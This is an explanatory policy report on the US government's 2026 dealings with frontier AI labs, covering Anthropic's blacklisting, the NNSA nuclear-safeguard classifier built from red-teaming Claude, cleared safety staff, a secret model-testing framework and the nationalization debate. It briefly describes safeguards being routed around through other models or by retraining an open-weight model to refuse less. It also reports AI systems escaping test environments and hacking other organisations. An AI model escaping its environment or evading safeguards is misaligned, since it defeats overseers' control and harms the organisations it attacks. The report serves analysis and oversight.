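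The next company to insist on a restriction will have even less leverage. Sankar said that people who build applications on Palantir's platform choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nemotron. If OpenAI's classifier blocks an analyst's request, the analyst may be able to send it to Gemini or Grok instead. The department can also run an open-weight model on its own computers and retrain it to refuse less, without asking the developer for permission. So OpenAI's safeguards could work as described and still fail to prevent a use that crosses its red lines.

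One lab's safeguards can still prevent accidents with its own model, and they may block some tasks that require abilities the other models lack. But a lab's ban on mass surveillance cannot do much if another lab's slightly worse model would be good enough for the surveillance.

### Government use of Mythos during the exclusion

The government still wanted Anthropic's newest model for some work. On April 7, about five weeks after the blacklisting, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which made its model Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials across several agencies, and it later extended access to government partners. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, in talks that the district court's order calls "productive and constructive."

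According to news reports from around that time, also cited in the order, the White House budget office was setting up procedures for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were starting to deploy it. NASA could do so because Judge Lin had blocked the president's ban in March. The NSA's deployment is harder to explain, since the agency is part of the Defense Department, whose own exclusion of Anthropic was still in force.

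Lin thought these discussions were hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage, and the government gave her no evidence to explain them. One possible explanation is that an agency can safely use an untrusted model for some kinds of defensive work. If Mythos reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can check whether the flaw exists, but a commander in the middle of an operation may have no time to check an answer. That would be an argument for limiting Anthropic to work that people can verify, but the department did not make that distinction when it ordered the removal of Anthropic's products.

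The government's interest in Mythos suggests that other companies' models were not full substitutes for it in cybersecurity. Price may also have been a factor, because Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to national-security customers. Defensive work also didn't conflict with Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, so the agencies could use Mythos without giving in on either.

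Officials still disagreed about Anthropic in September, when a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company.

That month, Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leader in AI changes every month, "maybe every week". Having several suppliers protects the department if one of them falls behind. By the same reasoning, the department might regret excluding any leading lab, because if that lab takes the lead, the department has to use a worse model or find a way around its own ban.

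## Safety staff in classified work

AI developers usually know best how their models fail, but most nuclear weapons experts work for the government. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the two groups have to exchange information that each has a duty to protect. The best-documented attempt at this is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The work began well over a year before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and led to a new safeguard on the commercial version of Claude.

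### The nuclear classifier

An ordinary safety tester can't judge a model's answers about weapons design, because much of the information needed to check them is secret. The tester has to know whether an answer is correct, since a wrong one would not help anyone build a bomb. A government physicist who knows the correct answer can't simply tell the company, because confirming a single detail might reveal a secret. Even a list of good test questions could reveal which steps are difficult. The tests therefore require experts with clearances and a secure place to run the model.

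NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, trying to make it give out dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of these tests, the two sides began building a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's safety staff could read, and they turned it into a classifier that works in real time.

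Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on artificial prompts because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect its secrets. NNSA supplied examples, and Anthropic generated a larger set of dangerous and harmless prompts from them. Anthropic ran the set through the classifier, NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. The set contained more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

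Anthropic announced the classifier's results on August 21, 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*). It labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly, catching 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones and flagging none of the harmless ones.

The classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2 percent of dangerous prompts it missed, which made up 3.8 percent of all the test prompts. So about 73 percent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were dangerous. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 dangerous prompts and 80 harmless ones.

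A test with only 80 harmless prompts can't establish that false alarms never happen. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of the 80. That error rate would matter a great deal in practice, because hardly any real users are trying to build nuclear weapons.

As a hypothetical example, suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear topics, 100 of them dangerous. If the classifier performs as well as it did in the test, it catches about 95 of the 100. The table shows how the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, changes the result.

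| False-positive rate | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 1% |

In the last row, reviewers would have to go through more than 10,000 conversations to find the 95 that matter. The headline figure of "96 percent accuracy" is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a single alert.

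Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which reviews many flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught some of its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That was a fair blind test, though the red-teamers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, which a careful spy would avoid. Anthropic said the classifier performed well on real traffic, but its account does not give a false-positive rate for that traffic.

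The same classifier would need a lot of changes to work on a weapons laboratory's network, where staff discuss weapons design every day. A dangerous conversation there might differ from a routine one only in who is asking and why. Someone would also have to read the flagged conversations, and on military systems Anthropic can't even see the risk scores.

Still, the project is good evidence that secret knowledge can improve a public safeguard. NNSA gave Anthropic's staff a list they could use without learning the weapons secrets behind it. But they have to trust NNSA that the list is complete, and outside researchers can't check it at all. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

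### The stop-work orders

President Trump's order of February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology also affected NNSA. The agency told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On March 6, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an agency spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

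Neither the court nor the spokesperson identified the projects that stopped. If NNSA was funding the nuclear safety tests, the instruction was broad enough to include them, because red-teaming Claude requires using it. Testing Claude for weapons knowledge helps protect the country from the model and, unlike drafting memos with it, doesn't make an agency dependent on it, so a government that distrusted Anthropic had more reason than before to continue the tests.

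The existing classifier probably kept working, because Anthropic runs it on its own service. The pause would have done more harm to the next version. Each new model may know more than the last, users find new ways to phrase dangerous requests, and Anthropic needs NNSA's experts to confirm which answers are dangerous. Anthropic announced Mythos, its most powerful model at that point, on April 7.

Judge Lin blocked the president's order on March 26, so NNSA no longer had to keep the work on hold. But she did not require any agency to restart a project, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced whether the tests resumed.

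### Two kinds of cleared employee at OpenAI

When OpenAI announced the agreement in February 2026, it promised that two groups of its own staff would take part in its classified work, in very different jobs. "Cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers" would help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

The engineers' job is to make the models useful. The Intercept reported that, under the contract amendment of February 27, they help government employees install and operate OpenAI's system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, parts of the individual armed services and headquarters in a theatre of war. Under Secretary Michael thought Anthropic's engineers had helped make Claude "deeply embedded" in the department, so a lab also has a commercial reason to send them.

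In its announcement, OpenAI presents the researchers mainly as a check on how the military uses its models. It says that having staff "in the loop" gives "additional assurance" that nobody will use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It also says that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like ordinary product development.

Suppose an analyst at a combatant command complains that the model keeps refusing to match phone numbers to names. An engineer would try to make the task work, perhaps by rewriting the standing instructions. A safety researcher should first ask whose phones they are. The refusal was probably a mistake and the engineer's fix is right if the phones belong to foreign officers, but if they belong to Americans at a protest, the refusal may be the only thing preventing a breach of the contract.

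Someone whose job is to look for misuse, and who doesn't report to the customer, is more likely than the engineer to ask that question. The engineer would probably hear about the refusal first and could ask it too, but engineers will find it hard to question the work of people they sit beside and have come to help.

How much the researchers can do depends on what OpenAI means by "in the loop". In debates about autonomous weapons, the phrase usually means that a person must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI's researchers might instead see alerts after the event, read an occasional summary, or only advise on updates to the classifiers. In its announcement, OpenAI did not say how many researchers are cleared, which prompts they can read, or whether they can stop a use. The redacted "System Oversight" section of the contract may cover some of this.

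A clearance alone would not let safety staff monitor classified use. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance and still could not see the Defense Department's prompts. The researchers' access also matters more than their number, because one researcher who receives live alerts and can suspend a user would be a better safeguard than twenty who read a monthly report. OpenAI may have given its researchers similar access and authority, but there is too little public evidence to tell, and the missing details do not show that they lack power.

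### Protest by employees

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco. They argued that the government's measures would "chill open deliberation" and "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". The district court cited the brief when it found that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking out.

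The brief probably had little effect on the case, since the government did not dispute that point. The case was also about how the government had treated Anthropic, and the ruling did not change any other lab's contract terms. Even so, the employees described how seeing the government punish a company for discussing its model's limits gives researchers a reason to keep quiet about the limits of other models.

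Employees had less success when they opposed their own company's deal. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the company's classified agreement in April 2026, and Google went ahead. The 2018 protest over Project Maven, which came before Google's pledge against weapons, was much larger. In 2026, Google's leaders had also just seen what happened to Anthropic for insisting on limits. Google's contract reportedly contains wording against mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons, but Google may have wanted that wording even without the letter.

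OpenAI is the clearest case of a lab changing its terms under pressure. It added its ban on domestic surveillance within days of a public backlash. Employees may have contributed to that pressure, but the timing alone doesn't show how much of it came from them rather than from customers, journalists and civil liberties groups.

In a larger staff letter from 2026, more than 1,300 senior staff at the big technology companies asked the government to develop ways of slowing AI development, CNN's Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The letter was not about military work. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, which must have made it easier to sign than a letter against one's own employer.

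Secrecy makes protest over classified work even harder. The employees who left Google over Maven could explain their reasons because newspapers had already described the project. A cleared employee who resigns over a secret use of a model can't describe that use in public, so colleagues and reporters would have trouble telling whether the resignation was a serious warning or an ordinary change of job.

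### Reporting a fault on a classified network

If one of OpenAI's cleared researchers found, on the commercial service, that a certain style of instruction makes the model ignore its safety training, the researcher would send a report and the conversation to the people who train the model. They could reproduce the fault the same day. OpenAI might later publish the finding so that other labs could check their own models.

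On a classified network, the attached conversation may contain secret information, which would make the report secret too. Only colleagues with the right clearance and a need to know could then read it, and only on approved systems. A foreign national couldn't open it, even if they were the best person to fix the fault. The researcher could write a version without the secrets, but the government decides what counts as secret and would have to approve that version before it left the network. A scientific paper about the fault would need the same approval.

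NNSA's list of warning signs shows that an agency can produce such a version when it wants to. But that list was planned and followed a year of joint work, whereas a newly discovered fault may be urgent. The clauses OpenAI has published contain no procedure for passing safety findings to uncleared staff, though the redacted parts of the contract or an informal arrangement may provide one.

The researcher might also want to warn colleagues who are about to release a new model with the same weakness. Without permission to explain, the researcher could only tell them to wait. A cleared executive, if the company had one, could hear the full reason and delay the release. The warning would then depend on one or two people, and the engineers would have to accept the decision on trust.

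Events in the summer of 2026 show what open reporting can achieve. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI system had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another organisation. Gold reported that Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to search their own records, or they may have been investigating already. All the companies were tightening their testing, and OpenAI planned to pause model training for several weeks while it made changes. If the first escape had happened on a classified network, the other labs might never have heard of it.

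Some secrecy is sensible. A detailed report on how to defeat a model's safeguards is also a guide for attackers, and labs sometimes delay publication even when nothing is classified. Secrecy also makes some safety work possible, since NNSA's experts could not have tested Claude's knowledge of weapons in the open. Secrecy is riskiest when an ordinary fault appears in a secret conversation, because the developer needs to know about the fault, which may not itself be sensitive.

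### The secret testing framework of August 2026

By August 2026, secrecy had spread to safety work on models for the general public. An executive order of June 2 had given officials 60 days to write a framework for testing the most powerful models before release. On August 4 they reviewed a draft in Washington with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know the details. The White House finished the framework that month but still had not released it on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

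The framework covers tests before a model's public release, not its later use on classified networks. It is voluntary, and the executive order states that it is not a licensing requirement. The headline of *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) called these tests "secret safety measures", which could wrongly suggest that the White House and the labs had agreed on hidden safeguards for military AI.

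Some of the details came out anyway, but important questions remain. Under the order, companies have "up to 30 days" to give the government a model before its release. Coleman (2026) wrote in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, and that the framework excludes models anyone can download. A month would give testers time to look for unexpected dangers, while a few days might only be enough to run tests they had already prepared. Gold found that even people inside the companies were unsure which models the framework covered.

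Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations think tank called keeping the framework private "baffling" and wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A Semafor columnist agreed that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars, but thought the more likely problem was that the government had not yet developed much worth hiding. Both criticisms could be right, because secrecy would also hide a framework that contained very little.

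Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a company could train its model to pass them and some questions might reveal how to carry out an attack. It is much harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models the government tests, who tests them and how long the testers have. Forlini wrote that the White House's reasons were unclear.

An unpublished framework is difficult for a lab's safety staff to use. An employee who thinks the company has skipped a test can't appeal to a public rule, and may not know what the rule is unless the company shares it internally. Researchers at universities and at labs outside the framework can't point out a danger that the tests miss.

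The government's own testers have also become quieter. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models with a staff of about 30 and less than $15 million a year. On May 5 it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. Gold reported that within days the White House had CAISI delete the announcement, and then told it not to communicate with the public or meet with other agencies.

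In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Officials at the centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre can still test models well and tell companies privately what it finds. But independent researchers can't check its methods, and the public can't tell whether a company acted on a warning.

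Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that the centre is essential for some tests that only the government can do properly, such as checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Some officials would rather route the testing through the National Security Agency, which already works with the centre. Others objected that the agency's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work. If the agency took over, a developer's uncleared staff might struggle to get a full account of their own commercial model's faults.

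## Whether the arrangements amount to partial nationalization

In the summer of 2024, two essays forecast how the US government would gain control over frontier AI. Both appeared before any lab had a $200 million Pentagon agreement, so later events are a fair test of their forecasts.

### The forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

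Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that included the cloud companies. The government would not necessarily own the labs. He expected officials to step in because startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and because nobody in Washington would want a "random CEO" in sole command of such a powerful weapon.

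Parts of this have happened in a milder form. The labs are now defence contractors, and Hegseth's objection to a supplier's veto resembles Aschenbrenner's point about chief executives. Aschenbrenner also expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to change minds in Washington. In 2026 the labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' networks during testing, but the government responded with a voluntary accord, not a national project.

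The labs have not merged either. The department has spread its classified work over eight companies to avoid depending on any one of them, which gives it good reason to keep them separate. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still a year or two away, so he could be right, but the government has not been moving towards a single project.

### The forecast of many small steps

*Soft Nationalization*, which the research group Convergence Analysis published in August 2024, was partly a reply to Aschenbrenner. It argued that a full takeover would threaten the American lead in AI and provoke enormous legal and political resistance, since several of the leading labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion. It also argued that the government could get what it wanted with fewer drawbacks by combining policy levers. The essay lists thirteen groups of them, each ranging from mild to severe. Under "shareholding",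 for example, the government could buy a minority stake or the whole company.

This forecast has proved more accurate. The list includes government contracts, partnerships to build models specifically for the military, and security clearances for researchers, all of which now exist. The position in late 2026 also closely matches a co-author's comment on *Soft Nationalization*, which said that the government probably wanted only certain kinds of control. It might have a great deal of influence over AI for weapons and cybersecurity, but much less over commercial products, and own little or nothing.

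The essay was less accurate about what the government would want. One of the levers it lists is a state ban on dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons and some kinds of surveillance. But in 2026 the Defense Department wanted to remove bans on those uses, while a lab wanted to keep them. The harshest measure anyone used was blacklisting an American lab for refusing a contract term, and none of the essay's thirteen groups of levers includes it.

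A reader of the essay also pointed out that its case against full nationalization treats AI as a normal technology. The reader thought that officials would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles if they became seriously afraid of superintelligence. The government may therefore have avoided a takeover so far because officials haven't been worried enough, rather than because it would be too difficult.

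### The five levers applied to the cases

The government has used four of the five levers and threatened to use the other.

| Lever | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Directing work by contract | Used | Prototype agreements with four labs in 2025; classified-network agreements with eight companies by May 2026 |
| Deciding how the product is used | Used | xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted versions of "all lawful uses"; Anthropic refused |
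| Controlling people and information | Used for classified work | Only cleared staff may see the work; the government decides what they may share |
| Compelling supply | Threatened | Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act with Anthropic |
| Excluding a supplier | Used | Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws; a court set one exclusion aside and another court upheld the other |

The arrangements come closest to nationalization in the government's control over how the products are used, particularly in Google's case. If press reports of its contract are right, Google must help change its safety settings when the government asks, which gives the state a say in how the product behaves as well as what it is used for. The contracts themselves gave the department less control, since it initially committed only about $2 million to each of the four labs.

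The clearance rules are strict, but they apply only to people who work on classified projects. Convergence imagined the government requiring clearances for key researchers throughout a lab and restricting their foreign travel. The government has done neither at the frontier labs. A researcher at OpenAI who doesn't work on the Pentagon contract can work much as before.

Compulsion is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Lawfare reported that by February 27 the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act in favour of blacklisting Anthropic. But that day Hegseth also ordered the company to keep working for up to six months. Amodei had already offered to do this, so nobody found out whether the government could have forced him.

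### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth's threat seems to have concerned Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct what a company supplies and to whom. This power is much more coercive than the one the government had previously applied to AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests.

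Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's, a power it uses regularly, including for software. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and "allocate" goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. They have barely used it since, so courts have rarely had to decide how far it reaches.

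For AI, the legal position depends on what the government orders the company to do.

| Order to Anthropic | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Serve the department before other customers | Well established |
| Supply the same Claude without the contractual bans | Disputed, with the act's broad wording somewhat in the government's favour |
| Retrain Claude to remove its safeguards | Much harder for the government to defend |

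The dispute over the bans is about whether removing them creates a different product. The government could argue that the model stays the same and only the terms of sale change, which the president's power to set "conditions" would cover. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no one an unrestricted Claude. The act does not clearly say that the government can require a company to supply something it does not already make. The act's regulations also let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override that.

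A retrained Claude would look much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that find sweeping powers in vague wording. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused one of its requests. The FBI was relying on a weaker law, so a court could rule differently under this act. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a company's choices about how to train a model count as expression, which is an open question.

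Reports differ on which order Hegseth had in mind. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cited people who said officials had threatened to use the software even if the company did not agree, which sounds like dropping the terms. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, wrote that the threat was to make Anthropic redesign its product's "safety architecture", and called it probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in US history. A redesign fits only the demand for retraining, which Rozenshtein thought less likely than the demand to drop the terms.

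The power with the firmest legal basis would also have been the least useful to the department, which already had Claude on its networks and was not waiting in a queue. An order to drop the bans would have removed a contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Only retraining would have changed what Claude would do, and a court was most likely to block an order requiring that.

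Hegseth's threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour, but a credible enough threat could still have done so without a court ever ruling on it. A company that disobeys an order under the act risks criminal penalties, so its lawyers would probably tell it to comply under protest and sue at once. When Hegseth made the threat, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026, so any threat after that date would depend on a further extension.

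### The White House Accord

The government has also begun to direct the labs' safety work, mostly through requests. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, already signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The one-page accord calls for the companies to accept four layers of checks, including outside evaluation and independent board-level oversight, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

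The administration's AI task force then began turning the accord into specific obligations. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. The task force told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

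*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the task force and the six companies agreed on in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

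The government influences how companies run themselves when it tells them which teams to form and when their boards should meet. Convergence had included outside audits and closer monitoring among its levers. But under the accord the companies set their own standards, and Basu summed up the terms as "police yourselves". OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams, so the first deadline may require little of them. So far, the accord gives the state some influence over how the labs organize their safety work but very little over what that work contains.

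It is less certain how voluntary the accord is. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo recommending Anthropic's blacklisting, and a company might hesitate to refuse a request from him. But Anthropic, which had the most reason to fear him, wanted stronger rules. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start". The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which would give the government real power over safety work if Congress or an agency adopted them.

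The same question applies to the unpublished framework for testing new models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) pointed out in September that the framework gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

### Proposals for government stakes

Direct public ownership has also been discussed. In June 2026, Trump was planning to discuss with AI companies how ordinary Americans could own part of them, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, but no legal mechanism existed for either plan. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that US sovereign funds hold a 5 percent stake in each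 leading AI company.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $70 billion at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September, but it would bring few votes. Convergence's mildest example of a government shareholding is a 10 to 25 percent stake, which it said would give the government "some influence". A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, would give the government far more control at almost no cost. The reported proposals from Altman and Trump concern equity, not such a veto.

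A stake might even give the labs more influence over the government. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned $70 billion of OpenAI shares would lose money if it regulated the company heavily or let it fail.

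### The case for calling it ordinary procurement

Someone could accept all these facts and still think "nationalization" is the wrong word. Armies have always decided how to use what they buy. Defence contractors build to the military's requirements, get security clearances for their staff and keep military secrets, yet few people would call Lockheed Martin partly nationalized. Most American industries are also heavily regulated without anyone calling them nationalized. A reader of *Soft Nationalization* commented that government contracts and some forms of oversight don't deserve the name, and one of its authors agreed that it didn't suit many of the individual levers.

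On this view, the labs also remain private in the ways that matter most. They can refuse military work, their shareholders own them, and they decide what to research and release. They influence the government at least as much as it influences them. The department hired them to forecast AI risks and comment on its strategy, and the accord lets them write their own safety standards.

The exclusion of Anthropic is the hardest case for this argument. As first announced, it went well beyond procurement, because it also covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business. But the courts have since removed most of these measures. The remaining exclusion covers the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it, so it looks much more like procurement than what Hegseth announced in February.

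Anthropic's experience also shows that a lab can refuse. It kept both bans, and by September its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to a Reuters report that Basu cites. Google withdrew from a drone contest and still got a classified contract. But Anthropic could afford months of litigation, and a court stopped the broadest measures within about four weeks. A smaller lab that relied on defence contractors for most of its revenue might have had to give in before a judge ruled.

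A lab can turn down a Pentagon contract, but it probably can't escape the government's authority by moving to another country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the executive branch could use export controls and emergency economic powers to stop a lab from moving its money, equipment or model weights abroad. Unlike nationalization, this would not require approval from Congress.

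The claim about ownership and research is the best supported. The government has not taken seats on the labs' boards, appointed their executives or required permission for training runs. The D.C. Circuit's ruling puts some pressure on research by giving labs a reason to train models that refuse fewer requests, but labs can resist it. The government has no general power to order labs to change how they train commercial models. Military versions are different because labs build them to suit the customer.

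A lab seems to have the most influence over the government when it has something no competitor can supply. Anthropic had built the first frontier model on classified networks but still could not keep two restrictions in its contract. Yet less than two months after the blacklisting, senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei because the government wanted Mythos. The Defense Department has been working to make it rare for a lab to have no substitute.

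### Which definitions fit

The arrangements are not nationalization in the sense of state ownership. The government owns none of the leading labs, and the 5 percent stake Altman proposed would not change that much. Nor are they nationalization in the sense Aschenbrenner described, with merged labs working under government direction.

If partial nationalization means state control over some of what a private company does, the label is true of the labs' classified work, where the state has broad control over what the models are used for, who may work on them and what those people may tell their colleagues. But by this definition Boeing is also partially nationalized, so the label doesn't show that anything unusual has happened to the AI industry. It also describes the labs as a whole poorly, because they still largely control their commercial products.

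A stricter definition would require that the company had no real choice. The Cairo Review asks when a government would decide that a lab is too important to remain in private hands. By that standard, a contract signed freely wouldn't count, however much control the company gave up. Anthropic, which faced the most coercion, gave up the least control because it refused the clause. xAI, OpenAI and Google gave the department more control, but they did so by signing agreements.

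Whether the stricter definition fits those three companies depends on why they signed. xAI had accepted the clause before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, and there is no sign that anyone had to force it. OpenAI signed on the day of the blacklisting and Google two months later, when both knew what might happen if they refused. Neither has said that it would otherwise have insisted on firmer limits, but if either would have, fear gave the government a degree of control that it could not have bought.
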